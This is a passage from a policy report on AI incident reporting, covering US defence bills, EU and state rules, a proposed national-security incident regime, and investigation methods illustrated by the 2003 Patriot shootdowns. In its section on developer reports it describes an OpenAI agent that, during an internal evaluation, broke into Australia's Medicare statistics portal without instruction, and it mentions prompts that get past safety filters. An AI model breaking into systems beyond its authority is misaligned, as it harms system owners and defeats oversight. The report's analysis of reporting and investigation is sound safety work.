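The programme has stayed in the bill through every House vote so far. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the Armed Services Committee approved the bill, including the programme, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. The full House passed the bill in July with the programme still in it. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives the July vote as 216 to 212, but MeriTalk gives a different count.

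The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). According to a committee summary, the bill would write the Department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, along with "a centralized incident reporting repository". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) also lists AI incident and vulnerability reporting among the subjects of the House and Senate drafts.

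The full Senate seems never to have passed its own version of the bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. By November, negotiators were working on a combined bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that the leaders might release the finished package within days.

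As of early December 2026, section 1501 was in the House bill, the Senate committee had a related provision, and no final text was public. Because both sides had proposed some form of incident reporting, the idea has a fair chance of surviving, but the details are less certain. "Repository" could mean anything from a database to a full programme, and negotiators could keep a central store of reports while dropping the protection for reporters or the validation rule.

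### What contractors would have to report

Section 1501 lets contractors' staff report but sets no deadline for the companies themselves. S. 4656, the separate U.S. Senate bill, would add a notice requirement to their contracts. The requirement would apply to companies that develop or provide a frontier model for the Department, and the Secretary would decide which models count as frontier. A small firm that sells one image classifier would probably not be covered. A covered company's duty would extend to any model it develops, trains or hosts, which could include models it never sold to the military.

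New contracts would need the clause starting 30 days after the bill became law, and the Department would have to add it to existing contracts within 90 days. The reporting deadlines depend on the type of incident.

| Who must act | Matter | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Stolen weights, foreign-adversary attempts, supply-chain compromise, tampering (A–D) | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | 72 hours after discovery |
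| Contractor | Material vulnerabilities and concerning model behaviour (E–F) | The same Under Secretary | 7 days after discovery |
| Contractor | Other incidents that the Secretary specifies (G) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Contractor | Material new information | The Secretary | As it becomes available |
| Secretary | Copies of each report | Six named offices, including the contracting officer, Cyber Command and the NSA's AI Security Center | Not stated |
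| Secretary | Notice of each incident | Armed Services Committees of both chambers | 7 days after receiving the report or discovering the incident |

The first report need only contain what the company knows at the time: what happened and when, which model and environment it affected, the suspected means, and whether anyone gained access to the weights, training data, prompts or safety systems. The company must also assess the possible effect on the Department's missions, describe its response so far and name any other federal agency it has told. If it discovers a theft of weights at nine on a Monday morning, the Under Secretary must have a report by nine on Thursday and Congress by the following Thursday. For strange model behaviour, reporting to both can take two weeks.

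The start of the seven-day period is also easier to delay, because it depends on when the company discovers behaviour that the Department's guidance specifies, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. Engineers who see a model behave oddly may need days to decide whether the behaviour was material, and a company could prolong that decision. The bill would require the Department to issue guidance with examples within 90 days, and the examples would probably settle more cases than the statute.

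The contracting officer, who manages the company's contract, is the first listed recipient of the report. In the ASRS, by contrast, NASA stands between the pilot and the regulator. The section protects classified and proprietary information, but it does not protect a company from losing business because of what it reported. The company must by law report what it discovers, but it can put less effort into looking.

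The part of S. 4656 that matters more for the Karsa analyst would require "high-consequence" uses of AI, which include intelligence support to lethal targeting, to have an accountable decision-maker with the practical ability to pause or switch off the system. That person would also need procedures for "elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents" for human review. The analyst could then report a problem to someone nearby with the power to act the same morning.

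The Senate referred S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee in June, and the bill has not become law. The committee's summary of its own defence bill mentions the incident repository but none of these contractor deadlines.

### What binds agencies now

Without either bill, the United States has no federal programme that comprehensively monitors AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. Existing duties cover only some incidents. A standard clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires companies that handle sensitive defence information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The clause would apply if an intruder broke into a vendor's network and reached that information, but not if the vendor's model misread a place name.

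Congress has also required the Department to report on autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons, and must report annually until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal systems. Congress learns from these notices and reports what the Department has allowed, but neither requirement obliges the Department to report that a system failed.

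President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews afterwards. It also gave the Secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their procurement processes so they can adopt the most advanced models quickly. Neither order requires incident reporting, though the Department could add such a requirement to the revised directive.

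In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that banned some uses of AI and set minimum risk-management practices for others. In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind it and ordered a review of the policies that had followed from that order. NSPM-11 is now the newer presidential policy in this field, so agencies may no longer follow the 2024 framework.

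The UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. It governs AI from planning to use and makes named senior officers responsible for it in each part of the ministry. It does not appear to create a separate AI incident register, a reporting deadline or protection for people who report. An accident involving AI would go through the ordinary defence safety system, which has its own accident investigators. Like the American mishap rules, this system is better suited to physical accidents, such as a drone crash, than to errors such as a misleading AI summary.

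NATO has a general lessons-learned process, which its Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre in Lisbon supports. Someone submits an observation, analysts look for the root cause and recommend a remedy, and a commander assigns the work. NATO calls this a "lesson identified", and calls it a "lesson learned" only after someone has carried out the remedy and confirmed that it helped. An AI failure can enter this process like any other problem, but the process is meant to improve the alliance's work and does not oblige a member state to report an AI incident to the others.

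### Objections to the House design

*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* raises four concerns about section 1501, of which the first is the most serious. It gives the view of a firm that advises contractors and came out before anyone had tried the programme, so its predictions are informed guesses.

Under Section 1501, a person who reports in good faith will not suffer adverse action "on the basis of that report alone". Suppose the analyst's commander reads her report, pulls the log and reprimands her for approving a summary without opening the source. He can say that he based the reprimand on line 9 of the log. The regulation behind ASRS prevents this by also covering information derived from the report. The word "alone" causes another problem when a manager dismisses someone partly for a report and partly for lateness. Federal whistleblower law is usually more favourable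 to the employee, who has to show only that her disclosure contributed to the decision. The agency must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

Contractors' employees may have even less protection. The section forbids retaliation "by the Department", so a subcontractor could arguably dismiss its own engineer for using the channel. Other statutes protect contractors' staff who disclose dangers to safety or breaches of law, but a near miss with a summary tool may not count as either.

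The drafters had reason to limit the promise, since one that covered everything in a report would let a reckless operator escape discipline by confessing first. Congress could address this as ASRS has for decades, by barring the use of the report and anything derived from it, waiving penalties for inadvertent errors that people report within ten days, and excluding deliberate violations and crimes. It could also replace "on the basis of that report alone" with "because of that report, in whole or in part". The analyst could then report her own lapse without being penalised for it, and a colleague who had deliberately bypassed the approval screen would still face punishment.

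The alert also calls the definitions of incidents and vulnerabilities "incredibly broad", which raises the question of how many reports units would file. The experience of ASRS is encouraging. If a first reading takes 15 minutes, 100,000 reports a year need about 25,000 hours, or some 15 full-time analysts, which is a small office for an organisation the size of the Department of Defense. But if units reported every error that a person catches, forty classifiers with 200 caught errors a day each would produce 2.9 million reports a year and need about 430 analysts. Limb (D) of the definition sets conditions for near misses that should prevent most of these reports. For high-volume tools, the official could also allow routine errors to be counted in the log, and ask for a report only when the error rate passes a set limit or an operator sees something new.

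Contractors might share less, and in particular hold back unfinished models, if every weakness becomes a reportable vulnerability. This seems plausible, and the text adds to the problem unnecessarily. Its procedures for protecting proprietary information apply to what people submit through the protected disclosure process. For compulsory reports, it includes only a general instruction that the programme should emphasise such protection. A company could reasonably worry that a report on its prototype would reach a competitor or be used in the next contract decision. The remedy is to extend the same protection to compulsory reports and to let investigators promise the engineers confidentiality, as the Air Force does with aircraft manufacturers. A duty such as the one in S. 4656 would also help, since a company could not gain an advantage by saying less than its rivals.

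The last concern is that reporting will slow the adoption of AI. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But section 1501 adds no approval step before deployment. The main delay comes afterwards, when a Department-wide fault keeps a system out of use until someone has validated the fix. If the Department deploys new models within 30 days of their release, testers will have had little time with them, and people like the Karsa analyst will be the first to encounter many of the faults.

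## Reports from AI developers to governments

A government can learn of a dangerous event inside an AI company from the company, an employee, a journalist or the victim. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not notice the break-in until OpenAI emailed it almost three months later. Australia had no rule requiring AI developers to report such events.

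### The Medicare portal

The agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After failing to reach non-public data at another health agency, it found a way to make the Medicare statistics server carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public files. This happened between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in San Francisco). The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

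OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The company then waited another 29 days. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to establish more of what happened before contacting the organisations affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

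That email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it about 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, heard about it half an hour before the portal went down. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. ASD's call with OpenAI's security team was scheduled for 22 September.

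Services Australia had rated the incident's impact "low", which was fair considering only the data. But the rating did not account for the fact that a company's model had broken into a government server without being told to, and might have done the same elsewhere. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. When a minister's adviser asked whether the AI Safety Institute knew, the agency's security chief said it did not, because the agency had first focused on handling a cyber incident. A reporting deadline for companies would not have prevented this part of the delay.

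### Deadlines in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that control electricity supply or screen job applicants. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. California and New York regulate the developers of frontier models.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty | In force |
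|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each member state | In practice with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
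| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

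"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines. Signatories, including OpenAI, commit to reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

The timeline below imagines that each rule had been in force and had covered the Medicare breach.

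| Date in 2026 | Event | Reporting clocks |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | None starts, because nobody knows |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | All start, if the company decides the same day that the event is reportable |
| 15 August | | New York's 72 hours end |
| 17 August | | The EU code's five days for a cybersecurity breach end |
| 27 August | | California's 15 days and Article 73's outer limit end |
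| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | The report is 14 to 26 days late |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions in parliament | |

Every reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of an incident. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 had passed by 12 August, and no deadline of this type could have shortened them. A duty to search for incidents could have, but searching is expensive. OpenAI told legislators at the hearing that it wanted to do better, and by then it was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on roughly 7,000 dedicated processors. A rule that punishes late reports without requiring companies to search gives them a reason to search less.

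New York's reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident occurred, so a company that wants to understand more of the facts first, as OpenAI did, can delay the start. It is safer to start the period when the company first becomes aware of the incident and accept an incomplete report, as Article 73 does.

None of these rules covered the breach. New York's law was not yet in force, and California's definition requires physical harm, a catastrophe or deception of the developer. The EU Act applies to incidents in Europe and exempts most testing of products not yet on the market.

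The Act's exemption for exclusively military, defence and national security systems applies whether a public body or a company uses them. A system with both civilian and military customers remains covered for its civilian use. For example, a company might sell the same fault-detection software to an electricity grid operator and an army. If a defect seriously disrupts the grid, the company must report it within two days. But if the defect shuts down the army's generators first, the Act does not require the company to tell the authority that could have warned the grid operator. Member states can fill this gap with their own laws or defence contracts, but the Act sets no common form, deadline or recipient for such reports.

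### A regime for threats to national security

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a three-stage regime for the United States. It starts from what a company has promised, whereas civilian statutes start from harm and then set out whether the company must report it.

In the preparatory stage, a company that wants to release a frontier model writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. A broad claim, such as one about cyberattacks, rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence. The company might claim that the model cannot help technically trained people who are not security experts find and exploit software flaws, and support this with a trial in which such people did no better with the model than without it. An incident is "any event which weakens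 a claim" in the case. If the company later catches someone using the model to attack an electricity substation, it must report this even if the attack fails.

An AI developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, through a phone line or inbox monitored around the clock. The first notice describes what happened, its effects and what the developer has done about it. The agency then coordinates any containment, for example by warning a grid operator or bringing in the police.

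Ortega proposes two legal powers that would let the agency investigate and order countermeasures once the danger has passed. An "intelligence-gathering" authority would let it demand documents, logs, extensive use of the model and some access to its internals. A "security-strengthening" authority would let it order every relevant company to change its safeguards, including those that had no incident. Both powers would need legislation, as would the duties to write the case and to report.

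In a worked example, a company discovers that someone has used its model to write targeted phishing emails to staff at an electricity grid operator. The company, which had claimed that the model's guardrails could resist such misuse, phones the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the operator. Twenty days after the report, investigators obtain the attacker's full exchange with the model and find the wording that got past its safety filter. The agency then orders companies to add phishing to their national security cases and to test new models against similar inputs before release.

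The proposal's main attraction is speed. An employee on night duty can compare an event with a written list of claims instead of judging whether it "could plausibly" lead to disaster, as the OECD's definition of a hazard requires. But companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case in advance and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Deciding whether an event weakens such a broad claim seems about as hard as deciding what is plausible. The proposal also sets no standard for how much evidence "weakens" a claim, so a strict reading would make every successful trick that a hobbyist posts online a reportable incident.

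A larger problem is that the regime covers only models released to the public. The agent in the Medicare breach was internal, so the company would never have written a national security case for it. If the regime had applied, the report would have been due on 13 August. Ortega says that the same method could in principle cover internal use. After the events of 2026, that extension looks necessary, since a model under test can reach outside computers while running with fewer safeguards than a released one. The proposal also does not cover how companies should find incidents.

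### What other industries can show

The case for these powers rests on a comparison with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Ortega groups these fields with frontier AI because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people within months. All three have short reporting deadlines. US nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on severity; laboratories have 24 hours after certain organisms escape containment; and airlines must notify accident investigators immediately. The rules also cover events that could lead to harm. In 2024, a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment system had stopped working for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in trouble.

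Regulators in these industries have made general rules in response to single accidents. A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 led to research and then, in 1980, to new fire-safety rules for all plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

This is good evidence that fast reports and compulsory changes can work together, but weaker evidence that the same design would suit AI. Nuclear rules can specify which pump or cooling system failures count, whereas a national security case contains claims about what people can do with a model. Aviation is also an imperfect precedent for the proposal. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the FAA makes the rules, but Ortega would give both jobs to one agency, as in nuclear power.

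*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on a wider range of industries, nine in all: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes any reporting system along seven design dimensions. The last column applies them to the national security regime.

| Dimension | Options | Ortega's regime |
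|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Both |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Companies report to one government agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security, at national scale |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Any stage that weakens a claim |
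| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | The agency knows the company |
| Action after the report | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Audit and regulatory action |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that incident reporting systems rarely combine learning from incidents with holding people accountable, because people who fear a fine do not report their own mistakes. It suggests a separate system for each goal.

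It also makes a case for several reporting channels. An estimated 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and US commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7 per cent. However, the nine industries were chosen for their robust reporting systems, so they cannot show how often such systems fail.

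CSET's mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting follows the same logic. In the Medicare case, a mandatory channel would have carried OpenAI's report of the breach. A voluntary one could have carried a report of the agent's failed attempt at the other health agency, which harmed nobody. Citizen reports would have helped only if an outsider had noticed something, and none did. In aviation, by contrast, anyone can see a dead bird on a runway. An AI developer often holds the only record of what its agent did, so other channels can supplement its report but not replace it.

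### Must companies report?

In 2024 members of the US Congress introduced bills to establish or explore a national hub for voluntary reports of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a standards body that does not fine AI companies, so a company could report a strange failure without giving evidence to its regulator, and the hub could warn others. The hub could also accept reports of failures that legislators had not thought to list.

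OpenAI's voluntary scheme shows the limits of this. On 16 September 2026, six days after the email to Services Australia, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected model behaviour. Staff can flag a case, and reviewers put it on one of three tracks. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that may require notice to an outside party, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare breach would probably have gone on that track, which gives governments no promised date for the cases they most need to hear about.

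OpenAI had earlier discussed what it called the "wiki incident" publicly only after Reuters reported on it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI says the industry has no clear standard for such reports, and that the company is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. It told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome a mandatory regime.

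Australia is moving towards mandatory reporting. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the OpenAI Medicare breach. Recommendation 3 is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers went further and announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They planned to introduce legislation in 2027 but had not announced how many hours or days companies would have to report.

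The best objection to a mandatory reporting rule is that it falls hardest on companies that look for incidents. Recommendation 4 partly answers this by proposing to protect people who disclose incidents and near misses, on the model of Australia's "limited use" rules. These rules largely prevent regulators from using a hacked company's reports to the cyber agencies against it. A sensible law would require companies to report a short list of events, including any unauthorised entry into someone else's system, and would protect disclosures of everything else in this way. It would also need to require companies to search for incidents, or at least set smaller penalties for those they find in their own old logs.

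### Regulator or security agency

Under the rules in the table, reports go to product-safety authorities in Europe, an emergency office in California and a financial regulator in New York. A security agency has advantages over all of them for an event like the Medicare breach. Its staff hold clearances and can judge whether a foreign intelligence service is involved, and many such agencies work around the clock. But it may know little about how a company trains its models, and it usually cannot order the company to change them. It may also prefer to keep a software flaw secret so that it can use the flaw in its own operations. A regulator can order changes and impose fines, so a company's lawyers will want to review every sentence of a report before the company sends it.

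The Australian experience suggests that one office should receive all reports and pass them on within hours. Services Australia handled the email as a cyber incident, so it reached the cyber agency on the fifth day and the AI specialists on the ninth. An intake office could have sent it to both, and to the affected agency's managers, the same morning. The office that investigates could still be separate from the one that imposes fines, as in aviation. Separating them costs more and may cause disputes between the two agencies, but a company would not have to admit fault in the first 24 hours to the office that can fine it.

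### Who else should see the report

Governments, like companies, have reasons to keep incidents quiet. In September, Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent, while ministerial staff worried that the company would announce it first. The government later published the review's recommendations but withheld its findings, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons. The public learned about the nine days inside government only because a senator had asked for the correspondence.

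Secrecy is easier to justify while a flaw is still open. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had got in through the public reporting interface, without a password. Anyone who had obtained the email before the portal went offline would have known where to start an attack. A national hub full of such reports would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

But withholding the report also left the portal exposed. The flaw stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI documented it, and another attacker could have found it independently. AI makes such flaws easier to find, so keeping them secret protects systems for less time than it used to. In October, Australian agencies took down and urgently patched several government websites after researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language.

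The solution for an ordinary software flaw is to release information in stages. The affected organisation needs the full technical details immediately, and other likely victims need enough to check their own systems. The public can learn about the flaw after it is fixed. California's law allows a similar approach because it exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires the state to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

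Weaknesses in the models themselves are harder to handle. If an attacker finds wording that defeats one company's safety filter, it may also work on other companies' models, possibly with no quick fix for any of them. Ortega's agency would generate new inputs of this kind and require companies to test against them, so more people would hold working attacks. The agency could run the tests itself and give each company only the score, but engineers would then know that their filter fails without seeing the inputs that defeat it. It seems better to give the inputs to a few named engineers at each company, record who opens them, and accept some risk of a leak.

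## How a single incident is investigated

When a report reaches an office that can act on it, investigators have to establish what went wrong. They preserve the evidence, build a timeline, separate what happened from why it happened, identify contributing factors, test their explanations and recommend changes. A contributing factor is a condition that made an incident possible or worse without being its only cause. There were several in the Karsa error, in which an AI tool's summary gave the wrong village as the location of a rocket launcher.

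### From evidence to recommendation

Before anyone repairs the tool, the headquarters should copy the log, the model build, the settings and the place-name database, and have analysts write summaries by hand in the meantime. Once the vendor updates the model or a clerk corrects the database, nobody can study the tool as it was at 05:12. The headquarters also needs records of what people decided. Sidhu and colleagues list design changes after deployment, documented safeguards, oversight structures, and approval and escalation paths. In this case, such records could show who accepted build 3.2 two days earlier and who chose to collapse the lookup result on the analyst's screen.

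The tool's log covers less than thirteen minutes, but the timeline should start no later than the installation of the new build and run until the artillery cell received the correction. Investigators combine the log with the message server's records, the patrol's radio traffic and what people remember. Each entry in the timeline needs a source and an estimate of how inaccurate its time could be.

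The next step is to separate facts from explanations. One fact is that the analyst approved the summary 25 seconds after it appeared, without opening the source. One possible explanation is that she trusted the tool too much, but she may also have had sixty summaries to clear, or the screen may have given her no reason to look further. Hindsight makes the first explanation seem more likely, because the investigator knows there are two Karsas and the analyst may not have known. Comparing her with her colleagues would help. If most of them also approve summaries within 30 seconds, the cause is probably the workload or the screen, and replacing her would change little.

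The candidate factors are the query without a sector filter, the prompt that demanded a single grid reference, the hidden lookup result and the missing check. Investigators will be surer of some than of others. Sidhu and colleagues describe the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and the same labels would suit an investigator's working list.

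Investigators test a candidate cause by replaying the event with one thing changed. They could add the sector filter and see whether the error disappears, then remove the filter and let the model give two grid references. People are harder to test because the analyst now knows the answer. Instead, twenty colleagues could review the same summary in a batch of ordinary ones, with the lookup result visible to only ten of the colleagues. If eight of those ten notice the error and only one of the other ten does, the screen very probably contributed.

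Recommendations should be based on the factors that testing has not ruled out. A sector filter prevents this error whether or not anyone is alert, while an order to check sources works only if analysts have time to follow it. A good report also describes what the recommended change would not prevent, such as a mix-up between two villages of the same name in one sector.

### The Patriot shootdowns as a fault tree

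On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Like a modern image classifier, Patriot's software labelled objects for people who had little time to question the labels, although it did not learn from data.

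According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power, and that the battery had only one of the two sets of identification codes loaded. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, covering missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have. US Central Command's investigation of the F/A-18 incident found that the Patriot system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile.

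A fault tree starts with the accident and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The tree below describes a shootdown like that of the Tornado. Its probabilities are invented and are given per friendly aircraft that the battery tracks.

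```
Battery shoots down a friendly aircraft: 0.00025
└── AND
    ├── Software classifies the aircraft as a missile: 0.01
    ├── Identification fails: 0.05
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── The aircraft's equipment fails: 0.02
    │       └── The battery lacks the right codes: 0.03
    └── Operator does not veto the shot: 0.5
```

Small probabilities roughly add under an OR gate. They multiply under an AND gate if the events are independent, which gives 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025, or one shootdown for every 4,000 friendly aircraft.

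The tree makes it easy to see how much the operator contributes.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of a shootdown |
|---|---|---|
| The operator vetoes half of the wrong shots | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The operator vetoes 95 per cent of them | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 1 in 40,000 |
| The operator always defers to the machine | 0.01 × 0.05 × 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The failures share causes | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.95 | about 1 in 210 |

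The operator in the original tree stops just half of the wrong shots, so an operator who always defers only doubles the risk of a shootdown. Compared with an operator who stops 95 per cent of them, one who always defers makes a shootdown twenty times as likely.

The last row drops the assumption of independence. For three events *M* (misclassification), *I* (identification failure) and *V* (no veto), the correct formula is

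$$P(M \cap I \cap V) = P(M)\,P(I \mid M)\,P(V \mid M, I)$$

where the bar means "given that". In the Patriot the three events were closely linked. A missing identification reply was itself one of the criteria by which the software recognised a missile, so an identification failure made a misclassification more likely. The operator then judged the shot from a screen that showed a missile symbol and no friendly reply. Suppose that half of all misclassified aircraft also fail to identify themselves, and that the operator lets 95 per cent of those shots go ahead. The risk is now 19 times the original figure, although someone who tested each part separately could still measure 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5.

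The number of chances for an error matters as much as the probability of each one. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and noted that its batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft in the campaign. At a probability of one in 4,000 per observation, a million observations would have produced 250 shootdowns. The real probability must have been far lower, but with so many observations Patriot still shot down two aircraft.

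A fault tree contains only the branches that someone thought to draw. It also leaves out timing, which mattered here. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. A fault tree also represents the operator as a part with a fixed failure rate, without explaining that rate.

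### Why the crew believed the screen

The crew's decision looks like automation bias, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. The Defense Science Board's task force similarly found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust the software. That made sense against a mass missile attack, but in 2003 the Iraqis fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

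In a 2024 study of automation bias, CSET compared Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships. The two systems do similar work, but the Navy's training and doctrine gave people a larger part in the decision to fire. CSET concluded that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures, so having a person in the loop is not enough to prevent it. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because the Army and the Navy also differ in equipment, crews and missions. Relying more on human judgement isn't always safer. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

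Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that looks for the reasons behind such decisions. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Accidents happen when nobody enforces the constraints that keep a system safe, and this is possible even if every part works as its designers intended. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the model to a past accident. The investigators:

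1. define the loss, the hazard that led to it, and the constraints that should have prevented it;
2. draw the control structure, with instructions going down from each level and feedback coming back up;
3. ask of each person, body or piece of software in the structure what it should have done, what it did, and what information it was working from;
4. look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed;
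5. recommend changes to the structure.

For the Tornado, the main constraint was that batteries must not fire at friendly aircraft. The crew's information was wrong, so an analyst using CAST would ask who should have given them better information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through another battery. The British inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. Someone had nevertheless put the battery into action, under rules that let it fire in self-defence, and nobody had narrowed the software's missile criteria to suit Iraq. The analyst would also ask what the other batteries learned in the ten days between this shootdown and the loss of the F/A-18, and who could have changed their settings. A fault tree for the second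 shootdown alone would not cover those questions.

CAST gives no probabilities, so it can produce twenty recommendations without showing which matter most. It has no natural stopping point, since there is always a higher level of command to examine. Senior officers may also refuse to be interviewed. CAST's explanations are hard to test because, although investigators can replay a software decision, they cannot rerun the first week of a war with the communications equipment in place.

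### Causes inside an AI agent

Neither method was designed for a system whose behaviour comes from training. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that sorts the possible causes of AI agent incidents into three groups.

**System factors** stay the same wherever the agent works. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.

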